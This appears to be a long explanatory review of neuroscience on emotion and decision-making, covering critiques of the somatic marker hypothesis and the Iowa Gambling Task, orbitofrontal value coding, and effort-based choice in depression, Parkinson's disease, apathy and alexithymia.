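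Rolls argues that the orbitofrontal cortex learns which things lead to reward and quickly updates these links when they change, so his explanation of reversal doesn't require bodily signals. Damage there would leave a player with an outdated value for deck B, even if she could say that the deck was bad. Rolls thinks that language and reasoning can guide action by a separate route, which would explain how she could say this and still act on the old value.

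The patients may also have had other reasons to play badly. Many people with vmPFC damage become apathetic, and an apathetic player might not care enough about play money to avoid losing it. Others may enjoy risk. When Alan Sanfey and colleagues gave people decks that were equally profitable but varied in risk, healthy people avoided the riskier decks, while some of the patients preferred them.

A low score also doesn't identify the damaged area. People with damage to the amygdala do badly too, and unlike vmPFC patients, they don't sweat even after a win or a loss. Damage higher up and further to the side in the frontal lobes can lower scores by weakening working memory, as Bechara and colleagues accept. In one comparison, patients whose damage was confined to the orbitofrontal area played normally, and only those with larger frontal injuries did badly. However, most of the smaller injuries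 were on the left side of the brain, and damage on the right seems to lower scores more.

### Playing without signals from the body

The strong version predicts that people who have lost feedback from the body will play badly. Dunn and colleagues collected the studies that tested this.

| Group | What they have lost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six people with pure autonomic failure | Automatic responses such as sweating and changes in heart rate | Chose better than healthy people |
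| People with a spinal cord injury at the neck | Most feeling from the body below the neck | No worse than healthy people |
| 20 people with peripheral neuropathy, a disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord | Some of the nerve signals from the body | Slightly worse than healthy people |

The result for autonomic failure is the most damaging to the hypothesis. These patients could hardly have relied on the kind of bodily response that the Iowa group measured, yet they won more than the comparison group. The study was small, but a small sample can't explain why the patients did better. The one result that favors the hypothesis, on neuropathy, had appeared only in conference abstracts when Dunn and colleagues wrote.

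Another experiment added a signal instead of removing one. Patients with epilepsy played the game twice, once while an implant stimulated the vagus nerve without their knowledge. They started badly and moved toward the good decks with stimulation, but started well and moved away from those decks without it. Their overall scores did not differ, so this is at most a hint that signals from the vagus nerve affect learning.

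Defenders of the hypothesis point out that none of these patients had lost every kind of feedback. People with autonomic failure, for example, still receive signals from their muscles. The patients may also have learned to rely on the "as if" loop.

The second reply works less well for autonomic failure. Brain scans of 15 people with the disease showed shrinkage in the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which the "as if" loop is supposed to use. Bechara has suggested that people use the body loop when outcomes are uncertain and the "as if" loop when they are predictable. If so, patients with autonomic failure should have struggled with a game designed to be uncertain.

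Dunn and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to find anyone who lacks both loops, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

### What the sweating measures

Most studies that measured skin conductance during the game found more sweating before choices from the bad decks. But these decks also have the largest wins and losses, so the sweating could be a response to the size of the stakes.

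In 2002, Ian Tomb and colleagues gave the larger wins and losses to the good decks instead of the bad ones. People still learned to choose the good decks, but they now sweated more before choosing from them. Damasio's group replied that markers can be positive as well as negative, so the sweating could have been encouragement to choose those decks. They also suggested that it could have been a warning about large penalties, which the players consciously overruled. If sweating can be either encouragement or warning, the theory is compatible with any pattern of sweating, unless there is some other way to tell the two kinds of marker apart.

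It is also unclear whether people need the anticipatory response to play well. Eveline Crone and colleagues gave 96 students a modified version of the game and divided them into good, moderate and poor players. Only the good players sweated more before bad choices, although the moderate players also learned to prefer the good decks. The Iowa group found that some healthy people had normal anticipatory responses but still chose badly. They described these people as risk-takers who ignored their markers, but came up with this explanation only after seeing the results.

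Timing is another problem. Sweating is slow, so a skin response in the seconds before a card turns over may come from waiting for the result of a choice already made. When rhesus monkeys played a simplified version of the game, their skin responses came after they had decided and were expecting a reward. If the same is true of people, the sweating can't have caused the choice.

Skin conductance also measures arousal rather than valence, so it is a poor guide to whether a deck feels good or bad. In *The linkage between decision-making and bodily states*, Miranda, Duschek and Mata (2025) used the startle reflex instead, because people blink harder at a sudden noise when they are in an unpleasant state. Among 42 students, those who had done better at the card game blinked less hard, with correlations between −0.31 and −0.39. But the researchers measured the blinks after the game, while the students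 looked at pictures, so the result may reflect a general difference in mood or in how their brains regulate emotion, and doesn't show that a bodily signal helped anyone choose a card.

### The attraction of deck B

The argument for somatic markers assumes that healthy people learn to avoid both bad decks. Chiu and Lin argue that healthy players mostly avoid frequent losses, and that the design of the game makes this look like foresight.

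Deck C is supposed to lose as often as deck A. But each card in deck C pays $50, and the penalty is often exactly $50, so the player breaks even. Over the first 40 cards, deck C averages only 1.25 net losses per ten cards, compared with five in deck A. A player who simply dislikes losing will therefore prefer C to A without knowing which deck is more profitable in the long run.

To test this, Chiu and Lin changed the amounts so that half the cards in deck C lost money, while each deck's overall result stayed the same. They had 48 students play this version twice. The students preferred B and D, which rarely lose, to A and C, and the decks' long-term results had no significant effect on their choices in either game. Afterwards, the students still said they would choose B and D if they played again.

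The Iowa group had found that healthy people preferred the profitable decks even after other changes to the payoffs, so players don't always ignore the long term. But deck B also attracts players outside Chiu and Lin's version. Latibeaudiere, Butler and Owens (2025), in *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, cite a review in which participants chose deck B as often as deck D in 13 of 17 studies.

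The usual way of scoring the game hides this. The score is the number of cards from C and D minus the number from A and B. Someone who takes 10 cards from deck A and 30 from each of the others scores 60 − 40 = 20, which counts as success. Yet she chose deck B, which has the largest single penalty in the game, as often as C or D. If somatic markers protect healthy people from bad long-term choices, deck B's $1,250 loss should produce an especially strong marker.

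A person's score can also change a lot from one session to the next. Haynes, Haines and colleagues (2024) report in *Test-retest reliability of the play-or-pass version of the Iowa Gambling Task* that some studies of the original game found a correlation of only about 0.30 between people's scores in two sessions. At that level, the first score accounts for just 9% of the variation in the second.

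Haynes and colleagues tested a version of the task in which the computer offers one deck at a time and the player either takes a card or passes. When 39 students came back after about a month, the correlation between sessions was 0.69 for how often they played the good decks and 0.49 for the bad ones. These correlations are an improvement, but in both sessions the students played the bad decks more than 60% of the time.

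Low reliability doesn't explain away a large difference between patients and healthy people, because random variation tends to hide such differences. But it makes the original game a poor way to tell whether a particular person has weak somatic markers or whether people who sense their bodies well make better decisions.

### How much of the hypothesis survives

The evidence counts against the strong version of the hypothesis. Players often know which decks are bad by the time they choose well, some learn without the anticipatory sweating, and people who have lost much of their bodily feedback can play normally or better.

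The weak version has better support, partly from experiments that didn't use the card game. Richard Dienstbier and colleagues gave students a vitamin pill and an opportunity to cheat. Students told that the pill would make them feel aroused cheated more, presumably because they could blame their nervousness on it. Daniel Batson and colleagues gave people false readings of their own bodily reactions while they listened to stories in which freedom or equality was under threat. When they then had to choose between the two values, they favored the one that had seemed to produce the stronger reaction.

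Batson's false readings affected a particular decision but not people's lasting values, as measured by how they ranked freedom and equality in general. Both experiments changed what people believed about their bodies rather than the bodies themselves. Mice became more cautious when researchers sped up their hearts, which is better evidence that an actual bodily signal can influence a choice, though only in that species and under the threat of a shock.

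Emotional signals can also make choices worse. In an investment game, patients with vmPFC damage earned more than healthy people because previous wins and losses affected their decisions less. Bechara and colleagues accept that emotions can be disruptive and list when they help as a question for future research.

Defenders of the weak version still have to show that it explains something a simpler theory of learning doesn't. A computer program could learn to prefer decks C and D by keeping a running estimate of what each deck pays. Members of the Iowa group have modeled players' choices this way without mentioning somatic markers. A defender can say that the running estimate is the marker, since it labels each deck as good or bad from past outcomes, but then a marker needs only functional valence and doesn't require a body or a feeling.

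Dunn and colleagues suggest experiments that could show whether bodily responses help people choose. Researchers could give healthy players a drug that blocks some of these responses without acting on the brain, and use a game that is harder to work out consciously and doesn't require players to reverse an early preference. If the drug made players choose worse, that would be much better evidence for Damasio's original idea than the fact that players sweat before picking a risky card.

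## Brain recordings of subjective value

Damage to the vmPFC makes people's preferences unstable, perhaps because the area helps value each option. Researchers have looked for signals of these values by recording from the brains of monkeys and people as they choose. Most start from the common currency hypothesis, that the brain compares unlike goods by first giving each a value on a single scale. *Representations of Value in the Brain* describes this value as combining everything that makes a reward more or less desirable, such as its size, probability, and the delay and effort involved.

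The idea of a subjective scale is often traced to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 tried to explain why people will pay so little to play a coin-tossing game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $1 if that happens on the first toss, and it doubles with each extra toss. Every possible ending adds 50 cents to the average prize (½ × $1, ¼ × $2, ⅛ × $4 and so on), so the average is infinite, yet people won't pay even $10. Bernoulli proposed that the worth of money grows more slowly than the amount. If it grows with the logarithm of the prize, the game is worth the same as a guaranteed $2.

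Economists usually treat subjective values as a convenient description of choices. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) cites Milton Friedman's comparison of people making choices to a billiards player who makes excellent shots without working out the geometry. The common currency hypothesis is the stronger claim that the brain actually calculates these values.

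### Trading drops of juice

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported an experiment in which monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. Suppose a monkey prefers one drop of grape juice to two drops of apple juice, but four drops of apple to one of grape. Offered three drops of apple or one of grape, it picks each about half the time. At this indifference point, a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple, so the researchers can express every offer in drops of apple juice.

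*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three types of neuron found in the orbitofrontal cortex. The table shows what each type would track in this monkey.

| Offer | Offer value cell for apple | Taste cell | Chosen value cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grape or 2 apple | 2 | Grape | 3 |
| 1 grape or 6 apple | 6 | Apple | 6 |
| 2 grape or 3 apple | 3 | Grape | 6 |

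The offer value cell tracks the value of the apple juice even when the monkey chooses grape. The chosen value cell responds equally to six drops of apple and two drops of grape, as it should if it encodes value on a common scale.

These three quantities explained the neurons' activity better than alternatives such as the total value of both offers. The activity did not depend on which side of the screen a juice appeared on, or which way the monkey moved its eyes to choose it. In another experiment, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and orbitofrontal activity matched the trade they were willing to make. In rodents, however, different groups of neurons respond to the amount of food and to the delay before it arrives, which would not be expected if the neurons represented value on a single scale.

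### Stimulating the neurons

A neuron's activity can vary with value without affecting choice. In *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested whether it affects choice by passing electric currents into the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. Neurons for different juices are mixed together there, so a current can't excite only those for apple juice.

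Shi (2021), in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices*, explains how the researchers got around this problem. Offer value cells adapt to the range of values available, so the same change in firing stands for a larger change in value when the range is wider. Suppose the cells for each juice can raise their firing by up to 20 impulses a second, and that juice A varies in value from 0 to 10 while juice B varies from 0 to 4. A weak current that adds 2 impulses a second is then like adding 1 unit of value to juice A but only 0.4 to juice B. The monkey should lean toward A, or toward B if the researchers reverse the ranges.

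Both monkeys in this experiment shifted their choices as predicted, although the difference in ranges explained only about 28% of the variation in one animal's shifts and 8% in the other's. The current also made them respond faster, as they normally do when the juice they choose is worth more.

When the offers appeared one after the other, a stronger current during one offer made monkeys favor the other. Stronger current during the second offer also made their choices more erratic, perhaps because it interfered with comparing the two.

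The result with weak currents is more persuasive. If the current merely distracted or excited the monkeys, it is not obvious why they would favor whichever juice had the wider range. But the experiments involved only juice and three monkeys. Padoa-Schioppa went much further in comments to WashU Medicine, suggesting that people probably use the same circuit to choose a career or a spouse.

Experiments that switch off parts of the orbitofrontal cortex in rodents have given conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the medial part in rats after silencing the lateral part in earlier work. Neither changed how the rats chose between goods. Silencing the medial part did disrupt another task that depends on it, so the method worked. But Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of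 economic choices in mice*, found that mice chose erratically when the lateral part was inactive. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed parts of both the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum to make economic decisions.

### Bids and brain scans

Human studies often measure value with an auction. *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* (2025) describes a version in which each participant gets $20 and bids on items from the laboratory's store. A computer then draws a random price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys the item at that price. Someone who thinks a mug is worth $6 should bid $6, because if she bids $9 she could have to pay $8 for it, and if she bids $3 she could miss the chance to buy it for $4.

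*Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) pooled 24 imaging studies that used this kind of auction, with 731 participants in total. It found that higher bids were associated with more activity in the lower part of the striatum and parts of the right frontal lobe, among other areas.

In *The valuation system*, Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) combined 206 studies, with 3,857 participants in total, to cover many more kinds of task. They wanted to separate value from salience, which is how strongly something stands out, whether it is good or bad. A region that tracks value should respond more to winning $10 than to winning $1, and more to losing $1 than to losing $10, while a region that tracks salience should respond more to the $10 outcome in both cases. Because both kinds of region should respond more to larger gains, researchers can't tell them apart in an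 experiment that offers only gains.

The front of the insula and part of the striatum seemed to follow salience. In the vmPFC and the lower front part of the striatum, activity mostly rose with value. Of the studies that found activity rising with value, 56% found it in the vmPFC, while only 16% of those that found activity falling with value found it there. The vmPFC responded in 22 of 27 studies of people considering a choice and in 72 of 140 studies of people receiving the outcome. When people received outcomes, it responded about as often to money as to things they enjoy directly, such as juice, smells and music. A 2014 meta-analysis by John Clithero and Antonio Rangel also identified the vmPFC and the lower striatum as central to valuation.

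The evidence is weaker for losses. Only ten of the studies in Bartra and colleagues' meta-analysis reported activity that rose as a penalty got smaller, so the vmPFC may track the subjective value of gains but not of losses.

Money and juice could also activate the same region without being valued on a common scale. A more informative test is whether activity tracks the rate at which a person trades one good for another. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), a paper otherwise skeptical of a common currency, describes a study in which activity toward the back of the vmPFC tracked people's exchange rate between money and seeing attractive faces. This is fairly good evidence that some social rewards share a scale with money, though it may not extend to caring about a friend, which is very different from looking at a face.

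Value signals also tend to be closer to the midline in people than in monkeys. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai find this puzzling because the two areas have few connections with each other. Brain scanners pick up the central orbitofrontal cortex poorly, so human studies may be missing a signal there.

### Choosing without values

Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values but doubt that it usually does. Someone looking for an apartment can take the cheapest and consider size only if the rents are about the same. When people in experiments have to uncover information about their options, they tend to compare one feature at a time instead of assessing each option in full.

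People may not need to learn the value of each option either. Some learning programs keep an overall estimate of how much reward to expect, and adjust their tendency to press a lever according to whether the result beats that estimate. If four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, such a program can end up with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0 to press them. It then always presses the third lever, which earns as much juice as any strategy could, but its tendencies don't reflect that the fourth lever is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

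Stefano Palminteri and colleagues found signs of this kind of learning in people. Their participants learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. Later, they tended to choose the better of the losing options over the worse of the winning ones. This is a mistake if they were comparing expected rewards, but it makes sense if they had learned to pick one option in each pair and avoid the other. They could also have learned how good each option was compared with its partner. That would still be a kind of value, but not a common currency, because it would hold only within the pair.

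Other processes can also produce brain activity that looks like a value signal. Valuable things attract attention, surprise animals and make them move more vigorously, and people tend to be more confident when one option is much better than the other. Hayden and Niv give the example of a bee swarm choosing a nest. Each scout checks only three or four of about 20 relevant features, and the scouts then compete for followers for their sites. A scout's signals correlate with how good a site is, even though no bee has worked out the site's overall value.

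Some neurons also respond weakly to a reward when the alternative is better and strongly when the alternative is worse. Hayden and Niv interpret these responses as a record of preference, which the brain could form only after comparing the options. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute them to range adaptation, in which neurons adjust their firing to the range of values on offer. They cite a 2008 experiment in which Padoa-Schioppa and Assad offered monkeys three juices in pairs and found that neurons responded to a juice in the same way whatever the alternative was. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* adds that changing the range of values doesn't change monkeys' preferences, so the brain must correct for the adaptation before it chooses. This answers part of Hayden and Niv's objection, but it also means that the same firing rate can represent different values when the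 range changes.

The hardest problem is circularity. Researchers infer value from choices and then look for brain activity that matches it, so anything that influences choices will look like value. Hayden and Niv propose testing whether neurons respond the same way to an unfamiliar pair of 0.1 ml juice offers as to a single 0.2 ml offer. They knew of no such test in 2021. Shi mentions an experiment that came close, in which some orbitofrontal neurons tracked the combined value of a bundle of two juices.

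### The defenders' reply

Monkeys that see two offers in sequence tend to favor the second. They may value a juice more when it comes second, or they may value it the same and compare the offers unevenly. Their choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, but *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) argues that recordings from neurons can. The paper reports that the responses of offer value cells did not explain the bias, which arose while the monkeys compared the offers.

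This reply is good because a measure of value that can differ from an animal's choices is more than a summary of them. But it still assumes that the cells' activity measures value. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022), weak stimulation disrupted the comparison of offers without changing their values, which supports the distinction between valuing and comparing.

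In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) suggest instead that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the structure of a task or situation and uses it to predict outcomes, including their value. They point out that animals don't need the area for simple choices between rewards they have already experienced, which could explain why Gardner and colleagues' rats chose normally.

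Recent work has not ended the disagreement. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) cites evidence that the cell types found in monkeys are enough to generate value-based choices. But a model that can choose this way doesn't prove that brains do.

### Does a value signal involve feeling?

Even if the brain calculates values, those values may not be feelings. *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* points out that "subjective value" in economics refers to what a person chooses, not to conscious pleasure. Hayden and Niv likewise limit their definition to how much someone wants a thing, not how much they like it.

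Value signals often rise and fall with pleasure. Activity in the vmPFC and striatum increases with the pleasantness of smells and the beauty of natural scenes. Orbitofrontal neurons respond less to an odor that signals a juice once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. But people usually choose what they enjoy, so these results don't establish whether the signals follow pleasure or choice.

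Goods that are useful but not enjoyable offer a better test of whether the signal follows pleasure or willingness to pay. Someone may pay more for a snow shovel than for a bar of chocolate but look forward only to the chocolate. *Common neural value representations of hedonic and utilitarian products* compared books bought for pleasure with books bought for practical use, and linked both to a shared code in the lower striatum. This suggests that the signal follows what people will pay, although people can also enjoy owning a practical book.

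It is harder to find out whether value signals occur when a person feels nothing. Monkeys can't report how they feel about juice, and a bid in an auction isn't a report of a feeling. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai propose that the orbitofrontal cortex assigns a value to anything relevant to behavior, even when there is no choice to make. If they are right, many of these signals may occur without noticeable feeling, but this is a guess. Someone who reports no feeling may also have had a faint one.

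Rolls describes how one value signal could contribute to both action and feeling. He argues that the orbitofrontal cortex informs the anterior cingulate cortex, which learns what to do to get a reward, and also connects to language areas, which allow people to report their emotions. He places the orbitofrontal cortex "at least on the route" to conscious feeling. On this account, the feeling that accompanies an action need not have caused it.

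Suppose a hungry woman feels eager for a sandwich, bids $5 for it, and has high activity in her vmPFC. Her scan is consistent with three explanations. Her eagerness may have raised the activity, which then raised her bid. The activity may instead have produced both the eagerness and the bid, or the eagerness may have come from elsewhere and had no effect on the bid.

The stimulation experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities either, because the current may have made a juice more appealing to the monkeys or changed their choices without changing how they felt. To distinguish them in people, researchers would need to change how someone feels about an option without changing the value signal, or the reverse, and see whether the person's bids change.

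## Clinical loss of pleasure, drive and emotional awareness

Some illnesses weaken people's pleasure, their drive to act or their awareness of their own feelings. They offer partial tests of how people choose with less affect, though none removes it altogether. The conditions in the table often overlap but affect different things. The examples describe a keen gardener.

| Condition | What changes | The gardener |
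|---|---|---|
| Anhedonia | Less pleasure or interest | Her roses no longer please her |
| Apathy | Less goal-directed behavior | She doesn't get around to planting anything |
| Abulia | Severe apathy, with little spontaneous speech or action | She sits indoors until someone tells her to get up |
| Akinetic mutism | The most extreme loss of drive | She is awake but hardly moves or speaks |
| Alexithymia | Difficulty identifying and describing feelings | She feels bad but can't tell whether she is sad, angry or ill |
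| Pain asymbolia | Pain no longer matters | She feels a thorn go in and leaves her hand there |

The review *Neurochemical drivers of effort* treats apathy and anhedonia as closely related but distinct syndromes. It divides motivated behavior into working toward a goal, such as walking up a steep hill to a good restaurant, and enjoying the result, such as eating lunch there. A person could lose the will to climb the hill and still enjoy the meal if someone brought it to her.

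### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking" a reward, which is the pleasure it gives, from "wanting" it, which is the motivation to get it. Researchers can't separate the two by observing an animal's choices, because a rat that stops eating may have stopped enjoying its food or stopped wanting it. To measure liking separately, they put a taste directly into the rat's mouth and watch its face, so the rat doesn't have to approach the food or choose to eat it, as *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains. Rodents, human babies and other primates share many of the same facial reactions to sweet and bitter tastes.

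When researchers destroy a rat's dopamine pathways or block its dopamine receptors, the rat makes less effort to get food, but its face may still react normally to sugar. According to *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with extra dopamine run more eagerly toward sweet food and work harder for it, but don't reliably like it more.

Liking seems to depend on much smaller areas. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* describes "hotspots" in regions such as the orbitofrontal cortex and insula, where tiny injections of certain drugs strengthen a rat's reactions to sweetness. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that the fragility of this system may be one reason intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

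These experiments show that a rat's drive to pursue a reward can change without a matching change in its facial reaction to the reward. They don't establish what the rat feels, since a facial reaction is evidence only of functional valence.

### Working for rewards in depression

Doctors define anhedonia as a loss of interest or pleasure, a definition that combines wanting and liking. Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009), in *Worth the ‘EEfRT’?*, designed a test of wanting alone. In each round, participants chose between an easy task and a hard one. The easy task was to press a button 30 times in seven seconds with an index finger, for a chance to win $1. The hard task was to press it 100 times in 21 seconds with the little finger of the weaker hand, for a chance to win between $1.24 and $4.30. The chance of being paid was 12%, 50% or 88%, and was the same for both tasks. At 50%, for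 example, a hard task with a $4 prize was worth $2 on average, and the easy task was worth 50 cents.

Among 61 participants, most of them students, those who reported more anhedonia chose the hard task less often. All participants completed at least 96% of the tasks they chose, so they were not avoiding something they couldn't do. Treadway, Bossaller and colleagues then found in *Effort-based decision-making in major depressive disorder* (2012) that depressed patients were less willing to work for rewards than healthy people, and made less use of information about the size and probability of the reward.

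In the button test, pressing quickly is harder for some people than others, and most later studies included patients on antidepressants, which can dull the brain's response to reward. *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression* (Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues, 2025) avoided both problems by testing only unmedicated people and using the Apple Gathering Task. Participants saw a tree with 3, 6, 9 or 12 apples and decided whether to squeeze a handle to get them, which required 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their own maximum strength.

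The 87 people with current or past depression accepted fewer offers than the 93 people who had never had it, by about 0.38 standard deviations. A model of their choices separated three possible causes. Someone who is less sensitive to reward will accept 12 apples only slightly more often than three. Someone who is more sensitive to effort will mainly turn down offers that require the hardest squeezes, and someone with low general willingness will turn down more offers of every kind. The groups differed only in general willingness.

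Valton and colleagues suggest that people who have been depressed may lack confidence that they will succeed, even at a task matched to their strength. That would be a change in belief rather than in how much they value the reward. People who had recovered were also less willing to make the effort, so this reluctance could be a lasting trait that makes depression more likely or an after-effect of the illness. Healthy relatives of depressed people didn't show it, which is some evidence against an inherited trait.

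However, the evidence is inconsistent. Klein, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining effects of effort and reward magnitude on effort-cost decision-making*, gave the same task to 32 people with current or past depression, some of them on medication. They mainly rejected offers that combined low rewards with high effort, and those who were more tired or currently depressed were less willing to accept such offers. Steward, Culbreth and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue Symptoms Influence Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder*, link fatigue to choices about mental effort as well. A tired person may refuse to squeeze a handle even if they care about the reward as much as anyone else. *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation* found no evidence that, outside the clinic, people with high anhedonia used less physical force to earn rewards than people with low anhedonia.

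Depression also seems to affect pleasure less than its definition implies. Valton and colleagues cite several studies in which depressed people took relatively normal pleasure in things as they experienced them, such as a sweet taste. A depressed woman may therefore turn down a party invitation because she expects little pleasure from the party, but still enjoy it if a friend takes her anyway.

### Dopamine drugs in Parkinson's disease

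Parkinson's disease destroys cells that supply the brain with dopamine, and many patients become apathetic. Most take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or drugs that act on dopamine receptors directly. Researchers can test the same patient on the drugs and again after a night without them.

The neurologist Masud Husain and his colleagues have used the Apple Gathering Task to measure how much effort people are willing to exert for reward. In *Dopamine enhances willingness to exert effort for reward in Parkinson's disease* (Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues, 2015), 26 patients without apathy accepted half of the offers that required about 93% of their maximum strength when they had taken their drugs, and half of those that required about 89% when they had not. Their maximum strength was the same in both sessions, so the drugs hadn't simply made squeezing easier. With or without the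 drugs, the patients were willing to exert less effort than healthy people for a single apple.

*Distinct effects of apathy and dopamine on effort-based decision-making in Parkinson's disease* (Le Heron, Plant and colleagues, 2018) compared 21 patients with apathy and 18 without it. Participants could accept or refuse offers of apples, each supposedly worth a penny, in return for a squeeze. The apathetic patients accepted 10 percentage points fewer offers than the other patients and 15 points fewer than healthy people. They mainly turned down small rewards, even for a light squeeze. When the reward was high enough, they accepted difficult offers as often as the other patients and squeezed just as hard. Much of daily life offers small rewards for small efforts, like getting up to make a cup of tea, so this pattern could leave someone doing very little.

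The drugs increased acceptance by 6 percentage points, mainly for offers with high effort and high rewards. They had this effect in patients with and without apathy, but did not restore the apathetic patients' interest in small rewards. A shortage of dopamine therefore probably doesn't fully explain apathy in Parkinson's disease.

Costello, Yamamori and colleagues (2025), in *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment*, tested 31 Parkinson's patients with depression and 31 without. Reward size influenced the depressed patients less than it influenced either the other patients or depressed people without Parkinson's disease. Dopamine drugs increased reward sensitivity in the patients without depression but not in those with depression. Thirteen of the depressed patients took antidepressants, compared with two of the others, but adjusting for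 this did not change the result.

That adjustment can't remove every difference between the groups, because depression wasn't randomly assigned. Patients also knew when they had skipped their drugs, so their expectations may have affected their choices. Still, the three studies show that "loss of motivation" covers several problems, and that a drug can make people work harder without correcting the problem that made them apathetic.

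### A man who couldn't be bothered

Parkinson's disease damages many parts of the brain, so a case with more localized damage is informative. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man whose strokes damaged the globus pallidus on both sides of his brain. The globus pallidus is part of the basal ganglia, a group of regions deep in the brain that includes the striatum. KD had been outgoing and a music enthusiast. After the strokes he lost his job, didn't apply for unemployment benefit, and never set up his music system in his new apartment because he "couldn't be bothered". He spent his days waiting for his flatmates to come home and cook. His intelligence was normal and he was not depressed.

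In one test, KD had to look as quickly as possible at a target that appeared on the left or right. Looking to only one side earned money, and healthy people looked toward that side slightly faster. The table gives reaction times in milliseconds.

| | Rewarded side | Unrewarded side |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 206 | 219 |
| KD, untreated | 235 | 236 |
| KD, after one dose of levodopa | 211 | 238 |
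| KD, taking ropinirole | 183 | 208 |

The difference disappeared when KD stopped taking levodopa for four weeks, so practice alone can't explain it. On ropinirole, which acts on dopamine receptors, he talked more freely, took an interest in what was going on around him and found a job. KD is only one patient, and he knew he was being treated, but the changes in his reaction times and his daily life occurred together.

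### Laplane's patients and their values

The French neurologist Dominique Laplane had earlier studied more severe cases. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellectual abilities after poisoning or a lack of oxygen damaged their basal ganglia on both sides. Patients with this syndrome, which Laplane called loss of psychic self-activation, may sit for hours doing nothing and report that their minds are empty. Yet they can act and think almost normally for a while when someone gives them a task or asks them a question.

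This response to prompting suggests that the damage affects the step from a goal to an action. *Disconnecting force from money* tested this idea by comparing how hard patients squeezed a handle when told to with how hard they squeezed to win money. The damage weakened the link between the money and how hard patients squeezed.

Reasoning and drive can also recover separately. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* describes a patient who regained drive but still had trouble with planning and control. Most patients who lose drive don't regain it, and many also have some cognitive problems.

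It is hard to say whether these patients still had values. According to Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*, they recognized sad and happy events as such but no longer felt sadness or joy, and Laplane thought their "feelings" were mainly intellectual. A patient like this might sincerely say that his daughter's happiness matters, yet never think of calling her. He can still judge what matters, but his judgment no longer guides what he does unless someone intervenes.

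One could argue that the patient still values his daughter because he would call her if someone suggested it, just as a sleeping mother still values her child because she would act if she woke up. But he might also sort buttons if someone suggested that, in which case the goal comes from the other person. A better test would be to offer him a choice between the two and see whether he consistently picks the call and objects when someone stops him. If he did, his priorities would have survived the loss of drive.

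KD's recovery gives some support to the idea that values can persist without affecting behavior. It seems more likely that the drug allowed an old wish for work and company to affect his behavior again than that it gave him a new one within a few weeks. To confirm this, researchers would need to check whether treated patients return to the particular people and interests they cared about before.

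These patients also still have some affect. Some of Laplane's patients developed compulsions, and one couldn't stop counting ceiling tiles. Something still drove their behavior, even if it had little to do with what they cared about.

### Choosing without knowing what one feels

People with alexithymia may have strong emotions but have trouble identifying them. Researchers usually measure the condition with a questionnaire, which is awkward because answering it relies on the same ability to describe feelings that it is meant to test.

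Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Selective impairment of decision making under ambiguity in alexithymia*, compared 42 people with high alexithymia scores and 44 with low scores. The high scorers did worse on the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which players have to discover the odds, but not on a dice game with known odds. In a similar study, *Loss-Chasing, Alexithymia, and Impulsivity in a Gambling Task*, high scorers learned the card game more slowly and kept returning to deck B, which has a rare but very large loss.

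This fits the idea that people use their feelings to learn which options are bad. But deck B attracts many healthy players too, and the game is a poor measure of individual differences. The problem may also occur when the odds are known. In *Emotional and Decisional Profiles in Individuals With Gambling Disorder*, gamblers with more alexithymia were less sensitive to both gains and losses in unemotional decisions.

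Alexithymia is also associated with different moral judgments. Patil and Silani (2014), in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, found that people with higher levels of alexithymia were more willing to harm one person directly to save several. Lower concern for the victim mediated this association. This resembles the explanation for similar answers from patients with vmPFC damage.

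Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, found that people who accept sacrificing one person to save several tend to be more self-centered and more lenient about clear wrongdoing, and show no greater concern for people in general. Someone who would push a stranger off a bridge to save others may only be less bothered by the stranger's death, so this choice does not show that weaker emotion makes people care more about the general good.

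### Pain that doesn't matter

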